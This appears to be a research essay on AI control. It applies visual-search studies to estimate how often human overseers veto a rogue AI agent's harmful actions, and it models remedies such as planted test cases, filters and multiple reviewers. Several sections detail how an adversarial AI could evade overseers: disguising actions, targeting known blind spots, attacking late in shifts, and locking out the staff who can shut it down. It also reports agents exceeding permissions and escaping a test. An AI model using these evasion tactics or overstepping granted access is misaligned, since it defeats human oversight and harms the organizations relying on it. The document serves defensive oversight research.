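Better displays can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of showing what a web-browsing agent had done. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. In an earlier test, a participant believed an agent's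 log that listed three items added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two, and a rogue AI could write a false log like this on purpose.

People notice even less when nothing prompts them to look for a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate. Each of the nine scenarios contained an attack, such as instructions hidden in a résumé that made the agent favor one applicant. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. They had no reason to expect an attack, even though attacks were not rare in this experiment. The result is a reason to worry about people who merely work alongside an agent, but it is weak evidence about someone whose whole job is to look for harmful actions.

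### How much of this is due to rarity

None of these experiments varied the prevalence of harmful actions while keeping everything else the same. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an experiment that varied prevalence this way in image labeling. People missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one version, they missed more than half the targets at a prevalence of 10%. Researchers could run the same test with permission prompts by showing different groups the same harmful commands among different numbers of safe ones.

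So far, the results for AI agents are better evidence that a human veto is unreliable than that rarity is the reason. When a third to a half of the cases were bad, people approved between a quarter and two-thirds of the bad ones. People who judge agents' actions can therefore do as badly with common harm as volunteers in the early search experiments did with rare targets. If rarity also makes overseers less willing to call an action harmful, they would miss an even larger share when only 0.1% of actions are harmful.

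Replacing approval with a veto could raise or lower these rates. Users who want an agent to keep working have a reason to approve actions without reading them. A veto removes that reason because the work continues anyway, but it also lets through any action that nobody looks at. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown to cancel a reversible action before it runs. That would be a veto, and none of these experiments tested one.

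## Ways to make reviewers miss fewer rare threats

The argument against relying on a veto depends on the assumption that no practical remedy restores detection, and many attempts have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, January 2026) reviews several. Researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, and in another experiment showed the items in two halves to encourage a more thorough search. Neither reduced the low-prevalence effect. Filming people while they searched helped them find more targets overall, but rarity lowered detection as much as before. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried seven changes in their 2007 baggage experiments. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved the detection of rare targets, and it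 also increased false alarms.

A remedy that works by lowering the criterion normally also causes more false alarms. If the overseer in the earlier worked case vetoed 80% of harmful actions and 10% of correct ones in a drill, a criterion shift as large as the one in the 2007 experiments would lower those rates to 54% and about 2% on the job. A remedy that exactly reversed the shift would stop 2.6 more harmful actions a day but add about 780 false vetoes, or 300 for each additional harmful action stopped. A remedy that improved sensitivity (d′) could stop more harmful actions without adding false vetoes.

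### Bursts of common targets

The change that worked in 2007 was to interrupt the search with short bursts in which targets were common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the design. People searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags. In each burst, half of the bags contained a weapon, and people got feedback on their answers.

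People did not miss a larger share of the weapons in the 2% stretches than in the bursts. They apparently kept the lower criterion they had learned in the bursts, since false alarms also rose and d′ stayed about the same.

In the 2013 study of airport screeners, the fourth set of bags was a burst of this kind, and the screeners' improvement carried over to the next set, where weapons were rare again. Hopkin suggests that airports could let screeners search a simulated stockpile of weapons before they start on real luggage. Sensitivity also rose in the 2013 study and in a similar one with cytologists. Chen and Howe propose that a burst improves sensitivity only in tasks where rarity had reduced it. The pooled experiments showed no reliable effect of rarity on sensitivity, so an organization should not count on this gain.

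The effect of a burst also wears off within a few dozen cases. At one action every 8.6 seconds, that is about five minutes, and a burst of 40 planted actions would itself take almost six. Maintaining the effect throughout an overseer's shift could therefore use up half of the shift.

### Planted cases spread through the work

Airports already plant test cases throughout the day. Their system, Threat Image Projection, inserts an image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a traveler's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was not real. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

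Many countries require the system, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. It may also help screeners catch real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. The size of the benefit is hard to know because the performance data are classified and the airports may have differed in other ways.

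Becker's group ran laboratory tests of planted cases scattered among the others. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The experimenters added 50 displays with feedback, either in one burst or scattered among the others. Both methods raised the hit rate for the real targets by about the same amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2% and did not reliably change.

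The next experiment tested whether planting one kind of target helps people find another. People looked for either a T or an O, and the experimenters varied how many of the planted cases contained each letter. A letter's hit rate rose by about 0.8 standard deviations when it appeared in all the planted cases, and by about 0.25 when it appeared in a fifth of them. When it appeared in none, its hit rate fell slightly, though this could be chance.

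Eye tracking showed that planted cases helped by changing where people looked first. In a version of the task with 24 letters per display, planted cases raised the overall hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6% and reduced the share of targets that people missed without ever looking at them from 17.8% to 12.5%. For about the first 12 fixations, people favored letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in planted cases. They did not search more thoroughly. When there was no target, they examined about 17 of the 24 letters with or without planted cases.

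An overseer would probably respond similarly. If most planted actions isolated the wrong server, the overseer would learn to open the details of server isolations. That would help the overseer catch a common kind of software fault, but not a rogue AI that locked out staff by revoking their credentials.

Planted targets do not have to match the real ones exactly. In the 2007 bursts, people found more of the real guns and knives even though the planted ones were different. In another 2007 experiment, people looking for any kind of tool found more rare tools when a different tool appeared often. But adding a water bottle as a second target, in 44% of the bags, did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. An organization could therefore plant many kinds of lockouts, including some that take several steps, and hope the overseer learns the general category. Becker's group think this might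 work for categories such as weapons, but nobody has shown it yet.

Their last experiment tested whether planted cases need feedback. Planted cases raised the overall hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the rise did not reliably depend on feedback. People who got feedback did better overall, but part of their advantage may have come from differences between the groups, since feedback did not reliably change the benefit of planting. The improvement seems to come mainly from planted cases making people expect more targets. Becker's group still recommend feedback, because people who miss a planted case and are not told about it cannot learn from it that such targets are common.

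### How many planted cases an overseer would need

In these experiments, planting raised prevalence from an already fairly high level. The first experiment went from 10% to 25%, and the others from 20% to 40% when both letters are counted. Harmful actions in the running example are at least a hundred times rarer. If *N* actions a day include *K* harmful ones, the number of planted actions needed to reach a prevalence of *q* is

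*x* = (*qN* − *K*)/(1 − *q*)

| Prevalence the overseers would experience | Planted actions a day | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 194 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1,100 | 11% |
| 50% | 9,980 | 100% |

Few tests are needed to raise the share of harmful actions to 1% or 2%, but people in the early search experiments missed 30–46% of targets at those levels. Raising it to 10% would shorten the average gap between actions from 8.6 to 7.8 seconds. 99% of the harmful actions overseers saw would then be tests, so someone who vetoed a real one might reasonably assume it was another test and not raise an alarm. The system would have to show them immediately whether the action was real or a test, as the airport system does.

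Planted cases also let an organization measure what share of harmful actions its overseers catch, which it cannot learn from a log of vetoes. This second use may be more valuable to the organization than the first. If overseers catch 70 of 100 planted actions, the organization can estimate their hit rate for actions of that kind at 70%, give or take about nine percentage points.

Using planted cases to improve detection conflicts with using them to measure it, because planting enough to improve detection also raises the measured hit rate above what it would be without them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using two separate sets of known cases. One should have the same prevalence as the real work and serve only for measurement. The other can have whatever prevalence produces the best decisions. Accurate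 measurement is slow when harmful actions are as rare as they are for the overseer. Planting two a day would hardly change how rare they seem, but collecting 100 results would take 50 days.

### Planted cases against a second reader

Reviewing planted cases takes time that an organization could use to have two people check each real case. Chen and Howe compared these options in a simulation of breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. In the version with planted cases, only one person read each image, and the time saved went to planted cases, which all contained a target and raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe told the participants about the planted cases because a clinic could not hide them from its radiologists.

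The first experiment used faint Ts and Ls on a noisy background. Planted cases probably increased the hit rate, and there was weaker evidence that they improved sensitivity. People also searched images without a target for 22.8 seconds before giving up, compared with 13.5 seconds when there were no planted cases.

The second experiment used blurred disks that looked more like tumors and were easier to confuse with the background. Hits rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to propose a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one.

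These results come from only 13 or 14 first readers per condition, none of them radiologists. The two procedures also had different rules for confirming a suspected target, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of planting. Even so, it helps explain why Becker's group found no increase in false alarms. A T is easy to recognize once someone looks directly at it, so people can expect more Ts without seeing them where there are none. With blurred disks, the same expectation leads people to mistake harmless smudges for targets.

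Planted cases should therefore help a human veto most with mistakes that are obvious to anyone who reads the details. They would do less to help reviewers recognize disguised attacks, and would mostly lead them to veto on weaker evidence. A false-alarm rate of 20% would mean about 2,000 false vetoes a day.

### Learning what is normal

Planted cases and ordinary training both require the organization to know what harmful actions look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (2021) instead taught novice screeners to recognize 14 categories of permitted items, so that they could set these aside and concentrate on whatever was left. In four experiments with simulated baggage, the novices could search effectively this way. The experiments also covered some of the difficulties of real screening, including threats that are rare or hard to predict.

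This approach suits an overseer who cannot know in advance what a rogue AI will try. For example, the overseer would learn in detail what a normal server isolation looks like and examine any that did not fit. False vetoes would mainly block correct actions that were unusual, such as a new response to a new kind of attack. The method also would not catch a harmful action that looks entirely normal.

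### Telling people that they miss too much

Another way to lower the criterion is to change what people believe about their own errors. When Kunar and colleagues falsely told volunteers that they were missing 40% of cancers, the volunteers went on to miss fewer and raise more false alarms. They also took longer to decide that a mammogram was clear, so the criticism may have made them search more carefully as well as report more readily. Volunteers who were led to believe they were better than average performed like those who got no feedback.

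In an earlier experiment, Schwark and colleagues gave people false feedback after 20% of the searches without a target, so that they thought they had missed more targets than they had. This too reduced misses and increased false alarms, although people were also earning and losing points for their answers.

Caruso and colleagues think false feedback and bursts both work by making people expect targets more often. That would explain why neither reliably improves sensitivity.

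Deceiving overseers about their performance is a poor long-term policy. Kunar and colleagues chose plausible error rates and did not test whether people would believe much worse ones. Overseers who discovered the deception would have good reason to ignore later feedback, including accurate warnings. The organization could instead give honest feedback by telling overseers about each planted action they missed, which would balance the complaints they hear about false vetoes. They would probably still issue more false vetoes as a result.

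An easier measure is to ask reviewers to promise to be careful. Kunar and colleagues asked some volunteers to sign a pledge to search as well as they could. In a search for the letter T, those who signed missed fewer targets and had better sensitivity, with no reliable change in false alarms. In a search for cancers in mammograms, signing made no detectable difference. The signers had also read a statement about why finding rare targets matters, so the pledge itself may not have caused the improvement in the letter search. Kunar and colleagues suspect that people looking for cancer are already motivated, and someone guarding a hospital's network probably is too.

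### Asking which case looks worst

A more radical change is to stop asking whether a target is present. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), Taylor and three colleagues instead asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. Across three experiments with about 40 adults each, people showed a strong low-prevalence effect under normal instructions and no detectable effect under the new ones, which required no training.

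Requiring people to pick an item in every display works because they can't answer "no target", which removes the decision that rarity distorts. But they also have to pick something when there is no target, so if each pick counted as an alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 100%.

Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this by adding a second step. People first picked the item most similar to a target, then decided whether it was one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the low-prevalence effect came back in the second decision.

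An overseer could still use the first step to decide what to read. In the running example, about seven actions are open to veto at any moment. If the overseer spent three seconds on each of seven summaries once a minute and picked the most suspicious action, 39 seconds would be left to study its details. That is slightly more than the 33 seconds people typically took with the most informative approval prompt.

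Over a day, the overseers would study 1,440 actions closely and only glance at the rest. They would still have to decide whether to veto each action they picked, because vetoing all of them would produce at least 1,430 false vetoes. Rarity would still affect that decision, though less severely. If the overseers picked eight of the ten harmful actions, prevalence among the picks would be about 0.6% instead of 0.1%. A harmful action with an ordinary summary would usually get only a glance.

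### Two or three people instead of one

The evidence is mixed on whether adding a second reviewer reduces misses. In the 2007 baggage experiments, a pair of searchers missed about as many weapons as the better of the two did alone, because they tended to miss the same ones. But Kunar and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which having two readers did reduce misses.

The benefit depends on how the reviewers' decisions are combined. Suppose three reviewers each catch a share *h* of harmful actions, and their errors are independent. The shares that they catch together are

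majority needed: 3*h*²(1 − *h*) + *h*³

any one can veto: 1 − (1 − *h*)³

The same formulas apply to false vetoes, with the false-alarm rate in place of *h*. The table assumes that each reviewer catches 40% of harmful actions and vetoes 5% of correct ones.

| Who can stop an action | Harmful actions stopped | Correct actions stopped | False vetoes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 40% | 5% | 500 |
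| A majority of three | 35% | 0.7% | 72 |
| Any one of three | 78% | 14% | 1,425 |

Majority voting makes detection worse here because each reviewer is more likely to miss a harmful action than to catch it. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in data from students who classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. At a prevalence of 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers combined the judgments of three, five or seven students by majority vote, the miss rate rose with group size. At 25% and 50% prevalence, where individuals missed fewer than half, larger groups did better.

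The table also shows that a majority of three has a hit rate only five percentage points lower than one reviewer's, but makes one-seventh as many false vetoes. The group could therefore afford to veto more readily. With the same sensitivity (d′ of about 1.4), if each reviewer lowered their criterion until the majority wrongly vetoed 5% of correct actions, the majority would catch 67% of harmful ones. If any one reviewer could veto and the group kept to the same 5%, it would catch 55%. The problem with voting at low prevalence is therefore that every reviewer has become too reluctant to veto, and adding equally reluctant reviewers does not fix this.

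These gains require the reviewers' errors to be independent. If all three reviewers always missed the same actions, they would do no better than one under any rule. Errors from wandering attention are likely largely independent, because three people will seldom daydream at the same moment. But if a rogue AI has given a harmful action a convincing false explanation, all three reviewers see the same explanation, so adding reviewers helps least against the attacks that are hardest to recognize.

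Having all three overseers watch every action would also triple the staff, since in the running example they work separate shifts. An organization with a limited budget might do better to choose its overseers carefully. People differ in how often they miss rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* treats these differences as predictable. Kunar and colleagues also cite evidence that the low-prevalence effect is smaller in older adults, who search longer before giving up. But slow, thorough overseers may be less suited to the job when a new action arrives every nine seconds.

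### Ratings instead of yes-or-no votes

Epping and colleagues tested two ways to make group judgments less strict in an experiment with 290 users of a phone app that pays prizes for labeling medical images. Users again looked for cancerous blood cells. In the images that needed labels, 20% of cells were cancerous. A third of the images users saw were known cases with feedback, and the researchers set prevalence in these at either 20% or 50%. Some users answered yes or no, and others moved a slider to show how likely a cell was to be cancerous.

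At a working business, balanced feedback, in which half of the known cases showed cancer, reduced misses among the images that needed labels but increased false alarms. Planted cases had the same effect in the laboratory.

The slider reduced misses only when the researchers combined several people's answers. With feedback at 20% prevalence, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of cancerous cells whether they answered yes or no or gave a probability. Combining nine yes-or-no votes still missed 28%, but averaging nine probabilities missed far fewer. Someone who is certain that a cell is healthy and someone who thinks there is a 45% chance of cancer would both vote no, but averaging their probabilities preserves the difference.

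The averages were still too low. In one set of results, about three-quarters of the cells with an average rating between 29% and 43% were in fact cancerous. The researchers corrected this with a formula fitted to the known cases:

ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] = α ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)] + β

Here *r* is the original probability and *f* is the corrected one. A positive β raises every rating, and α controls how far ratings spread toward 0 and 1. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 1.5, an average rating of 30% becomes 66%, so a cell the group had dismissed now counts as cancerous.

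When the researchers corrected each person's ratings and then the group average, the group missed only about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. Correcting individual ratings alone raised the individual miss rate to nearly 60%, perhaps because each person had judged too few known cases for a stable correction.

This is the strongest result for any remedy that relies on people. A miss rate of 9% with 3% false alarms implies a d′ of about 3.2, compared with roughly 1.5 for the individuals. Averaging several people's judgments improves the evidence, and the correction moves the criterion to a sensible level. Reviewers only have to say how suspicious something looks, and the organization can then set the criterion by deciding how suspicious an action must be to be stopped.

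If the same rates applied to the running example, the overseers would stop about nine of the ten harmful actions but also issue 300 false vetoes a day. Each action would need nine ratings within its one-minute window, which would require 27 overseers instead of three. The experiment also had no time limit, and the 20% prevalence is 200 times what the overseers face.

The rating scale would also need to change. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false veto, the best cut-off for a veto is a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. People can hardly distinguish that from a 1 in 10,000 chance on a slider from 0 to 100%. A correction formula could spread out the lowest ratings, but only if the differences between them reflected real differences in risk.

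### Screening actions before a person sees them

All of these remedies become more practical when the overseer has fewer actions to judge. An automated filter could check each action first and send only the suspicious ones to the overseer. Real threats would then make up a larger share of the actions the overseer reviews, without anyone planting fake ones.

Suppose the filter flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of correct ones. The 90% is close to the 89% of dangerous commands that an automated classifier caught in Anthropic's experiment. Each day, the filter would flag nine of the ten harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,990 correct ones.

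| | Harmful | Correct | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged, sent to the overseer | 9 | 100 | 109 | 8% |
| Not flagged, seen by nobody | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 | 0.01% |

The overseers now get one action about every 13 minutes, so they have time to use the whole veto window. If they catch 70% of the flagged harmful actions, they stop 6.3 of the ten. If they also veto 10% of the flagged correct ones, they issue ten false vetoes a day. Without a filter, the overseer in the worked example stopped 5.4 harmful actions at low prevalence and issued more than 200 false vetoes.

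A filter like this avoids Sawyer and Hancock's prevalence paradox, because it takes harmless actions out of the overseer's work instead of attacks.

The assumed 70% could be optimistic, because the correct actions that reach the overseer are those the filter wrongly flagged as suspicious, and they are harder to tell from harmful ones than the average correct action is. But the overseer also has more time for each decision, and an organization could easily add a few planted cases to such a short list. Eleven planted cases a day would double the number of harmful-looking actions and raise prevalence to about 17%.

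Adding a person after the filter also lets more harmful actions through than blocking everything it flags. Blocking everything flagged would stop nine of the ten harmful actions and about 100 correct ones. Asking the overseers to decide rescues 90 of those correct actions but lets 2.7 more harmful ones through, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 33 times as bad as a false veto. With the ratio of 1,000 used earlier, the organization should either block all flagged actions immediately and let people release the correct ones afterwards, or hold each flagged action until someone approves it. Requiring approval becomes feasible when only 109 actions a day are flagged.

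Some organizations might prefer to show the overseer every action, with the suspicious ones highlighted, so that the overseer could still catch what the filter missed. Radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious areas. Kunar and colleagues report that accurate marks reduce the low-prevalence effect, but that people rely on the marks too much and miss more cancers when the marks are wrong. What people are told about the software also affects how much they rely on it. An overseer who sees a list of 10,000 actions would probably give little attention to the 9,891 that aren't highlighted, and might check them less carefully than someone with no filter.

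However good the overseers are, they can therefore stop at most the 90% of harmful actions that the filter flags. That 90% is an average over the kinds of harm used to test the filter. If a rogue AI found a kind of harmful action that the filter flagged only 30% of the time, overseers who caught 70% of the flagged actions would stop 21% of all actions of that kind.

Checking a sample of the unflagged actions by hand would reveal such a gap only slowly. Someone who examined a random 100 of the 9,891 each day and recognized every harmful action would find one about every 100 days.

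## The chance that a rogue AI's action gets past the veto

An overseer's hit rate is the chance that they veto a single harmful action. A rogue AI's chance of success can be much higher than the overseer's miss rate if it can try again after a veto, or much lower if it needs to get many actions past the overseer to reach its goal.

Suppose the overseer catches a share H of harmful actions, and catching one has no bearing on catching the next. If a single success is enough for the AI, the overseer has to stop every one of its *n* attempts:

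chance of stopping them all = Hⁿ

If the AI needs to complete *k* separate steps, and catching any of them exposes the attack, the overseer needs only one hit:

chance of exposing the attack = 1 − (1 − H)ᵏ

| Harmful actions caught | All five attempts stopped | Ten-step attack exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0.005% | 77% |
| 40% | 1% | 99% |
| 70% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
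| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The top row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. An overseer with a block rate that low would almost never stop five attempts in a row, but would still expose a ten-step attack, by blocking at least one step, about three times in four.

In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) draws the same contrast for computer security. An intruder needs to exploit only one victim, but a defender needs to spot only one sign of the intruder. Bejtlich adds that people are more likely to notice an incident as it spreads to more systems, provided they can see what is happening on those systems.

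A rogue AI needs to get only one action past the veto if that action does irreversible damage, such as wiping the only backup or sending confidential records outside the organization. The ten-step calculation applies to harm that builds up, such as revoking ten administrators' credentials one at a time. An organization can partly choose which case it is in. If it lets ten people shut the AI down instead of one, the AI needs ten actions to lock them all out, unless a single command can revoke all their credentials.

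### What happens after a veto

The five-attempt calculation assumes that the AI can keep trying because nobody realizes the vetoed actions were attacks. Suppose instead that a veto leads staff to discover and stop the AI with probability *q*. Each attempt then succeeds (probability 1 − H), leads to discovery (probability H*q*), or leaves the AI free to try again. An AI that keeps trying until it succeeds or staff discover it will succeed with probability

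(1 − H)/(1 − H + H*q*)

With a hit rate of 70%, the AI succeeds 30% of the time if every veto exposes it, but 81% of the time if only one veto in ten does. Raising the hit rate to 90% would lower that 81% to 53%. If the hit rate instead stayed at 70% but better investigation meant that half of the vetoes exposed the AI, the 81% would fall to 46%.

Investigating vetoes is hard when most of them are false. An overseer who wrongly vetoes 3% of harmless actions has a 26% chance of vetoing at least one in any ten. A veto on one step of a ten-step attack therefore doesn't reveal the attack unless someone works out why that step was harmful.

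### Random and repeatable misses

Both formulas also assume that misses are independent. This is reasonable for random misses, such as when an overseer's attention wanders at the wrong moment, but not for repeatable misses, where something about the action would fool the same overseer again.

Wolfe and colleagues showed each display twice to separate random misses from repeatable ones, and found that most misses in the experiment described earlier were random. In a second experiment, they made the Ts and Ls harder to tell apart. In displays of 18 letters, people missed 41% of the Ts on the first viewing and 36% on the second. If the misses were independent, people should have missed 15% of the Ts both times (0.41 × 0.36), and if they were entirely repeatable, 36%. They actually missed 20% both times. People missed a T on the second viewing about half the time if they had missed it on the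 first, and 27% of the time if they had found it. The researchers estimate that about 20% of the misses in these displays were repeatable, and about 11% in displays of 36 letters.

Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, investigated what makes a miss repeatable. Their 22 participants searched displays of 24 letters. Some displays contained two Ts, and participants viewed these twice. When both Ts stood out from the background, participants made a miss both times in 4.8% of displays, about what chance predicts. When one T was faint, they did so in 17.8% of displays.

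That difference could have come from the faint T itself or from something that made the whole display harder to search, so the researchers checked which T people missed on each viewing. People missed the same T both times almost twice as often as chance predicts (12.8% of displays, compared with a predicted 6.8%), especially when it was the faint one. They missed a different T each time about as often as predicted (4.9% compared with 4%). The difference therefore came from the faint T rather than the display around it.

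If the same holds for automated actions, a crowded screen mainly causes random misses, which a second look can often correct, while a well-disguised action causes misses that are likely to recur. It is a large extrapolation from faint letters to misleading descriptions, but a rogue AI would have a reason to disguise its actions.

A ten-step attack gives the overseer ten chances to catch it, but the extra chances can be worthless if someone who misses one step will miss them all. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, so their 13.6% hit rate doesn't show whether the same person would keep missing. If every tester would catch about one command in seven at random, the chance of catching at least one of ten steps is 77%. If about one tester in seven would catch every command and the rest none, the chance is 13.6%, however many steps the attack has. The true chance is probably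 between these two figures.

When a rogue AI needs only one success, an overseer who misses the same kinds of harmful action every time can be safer than one who misses at random. Suppose the overseer always catches 70% of the kinds and never catches the rest. An AI that picks one kind at random and tries it five times has a 70% chance of failing every time. If each attempt instead had an independent 70% chance of being caught, the AI would have only a 17% chance of failing every time. But an AI that switches to another kind after each veto would soon find one that works, and could then use it again.

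Misses can also cluster in time. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports a reanalysis of several sets of search data, in which errors came close together more often than chance predicts, especially when people got no feedback. If the steps of an attack come close together, a reviewer could miss several of them during one error-prone period. A second reviewer offers some protection, as with other lapses of attention.

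### Why extra reviewers can miss the same action

A second reviewer helps much less when some actions are hard for everyone. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analyze this problem for radiologists who use cancer-detection software. Applied to two reviewers of automated actions, their formula is

P(both miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + cov

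Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the reviewers' average miss rates. The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the actions that are hard for one reviewer are also hard for the other.

Suppose a third of harmful actions are disguised and the rest are plain. If each reviewer misses 80% of the disguised ones and 5% of the plain ones, the average miss rate is 30%. The table shows how many harmful actions get past every reviewer when any one of them can veto.

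| Reviewers | If all actions were equally hard | With plain and disguised actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17% |

The reviewers in this example never influence one another, yet their misses are far from independent. Three of them let through almost no plain actions but miss about half of the disguised ones. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that the same thing happens with computer programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that separately written versions of a program cannot fail independently if some inputs are harder than others.

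Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening mammograms that two radiologists each read without knowing the other's opinion. The first reader found 616 (71%) of the 866 cancers that came to light at screening or in the following two years. The second reader found only 82 (33%) of the 250 that the first had missed, and added 530 false alarms.

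The gap between 71% and 33% probably overstates how dependent the readers' misses were, because many of the 250 cancers were likely invisible at the time. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that only 20–25% of cancers diagnosed between screenings are visible on the earlier mammogram, even to reviewers who know about the cancer. If that range applies to the 162 such cancers in the Dutch data, the first reader found about five-sixths of all the visible cancers, and the second found about two-thirds of the visible ones that the first had missed. Most of the apparent dependence therefore comes from cancers that neither reader could have seen. Likewise, a second overseer could catch many actions that the first missed, but not actions whose harm shows on neither screen.

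Catching repeatable misses calls for a different kind of reviewer. Strigini and colleagues point out that software especially good at finding the cancers people miss could be very useful even if it were much worse at finding most others. Research on backup software supports this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that identical copies of a program share its design faults and so fail together. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* shows mathematically that using different development methods makes joint failures less likely.

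A simple program could check who would still be able to shut the AI down after each proposed action. It would catch an action that locked people out even if the description looked innocent, but it would miss every other kind of harm.

Adding a reviewer of a different kind does not always help much. In Anthropic's experiment, if either the classifier or the tester could have blocked each command, the share blocked would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

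### How an adversary differs from chance

A rogue AI could influence how closely its harmful actions resemble correct ones, how rare they are and when they occur. Targets in a search experiment and ordinary software faults, by contrast, don't respond to the person looking for them.

Making harmful actions look more like correct ones lowers sensitivity (d′). If d′ fell to 0.5, the overseer in the earlier worked case would catch only 22% of harmful actions instead of 80%, at the same 10% rate of false vetoes. An adversary could get past the veto even more often by choosing an action that looks more ordinary than the average correct one. If d′ were −0.5, the overseer would catch only 4%. A software fault could also produce an action that looks this ordinary, but only by accident.

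An average hit rate can therefore greatly overstate the chance of catching a rogue AI's action. Suppose an overseer catches 95% of mistaken server isolations, 70% of mistaken account suspensions and 20% of harmful credential changes. If these make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the software's ordinary mistakes, the overall hit rate is 85%. A rogue AI that knew the overseer's weakness would choose a credential change, which the overseer would have a 20% chance of catching. Without that knowledge, if it picked one of the three types at random, the chance would be 62%.

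How often an adversary attacks can depend on how suspicious the overseer is, whereas the earlier formula for the best cut-off treats prevalence as fixed, like the share of women who have breast cancer. If the overseer becomes less suspicious after a quiet year, an attack is more likely to succeed and therefore more attractive. The quiet year is also weak evidence of safety, because a harmless AI and a patient hostile one would both produce it. And as the prevalence paradox implies, every ordinary fault that engineers fix leaves the overseer with less practice at spotting harm.

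Attacks are also more likely to get past the veto late in a session. The block rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% late. If misses were independent, that drop would cut the chance of exposing a ten-step attack from about 84% to 40%.

Planted cases are a weaker safeguard against an adversary than against software faults because they mainly help people find similar targets. The same software tends to repeat its mistakes, so past faults are a fair guide to future ones, but an adversary has a reason to avoid whatever the overseer has practiced on. A 90% hit rate on planted cases modeled on past threats is therefore weak evidence that the overseer would catch a new kind of attack.

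Software, at least, can still use lessons from past attacks to catch new ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of attacks that Anthropic's classifier had missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. But Apollo produced both sets of attacks, so they may have resembled each other more than a rogue AI's attack would resemble past threats.

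Hiding also limits what an attacker can do. TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) argues that intruders are harder to detect when they stay for less time and take less data, but that both help the defender. This argument is strong when the harm depends on staying in a system for weeks, but much weaker for a lockout, which can do its damage in one brief action.

### Deterrence, crude failures and damage that people can undo

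A veto that misses many attacks might still deter some. Suppose a rogue AI gains *G* if its action succeeds and loses *L* if staff discover what it was trying to do. With a single attempt, the expected loss outweighs the expected gain when

H > *G*/(*G* + *qL*)

If the AI would lose nine times as much from discovery as it would gain from success, and every veto led to discovery, a hit rate above 10% would be enough to deter it. If only one veto in ten led to discovery, the overseer would need a hit rate above 53%.

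Deterrence works only if the AI weighs consequences in this way and believes that the overseer might catch it. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next week would have little to lose. An AI could also respond to the risk by waiting for a better opportunity, and the veto would then only delay the attack. None of the experiments on human oversight described so far measured deterrence.

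The veto may be more useful against an AI that oversteps its task without planning to deceive anyone, because such an AI has no reason to disguise what it does. AI systems have already done harm outside their instructions. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports such a case and says that OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier.

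In one example from Anthropic's own work, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. In another, it tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have interrupted the training of other AI models. An overseer who read either request would have good reason to question it. An automated classifier stopped both, but the low hit rate among Anthropic's testers suggests that many people would have approved them without reading.

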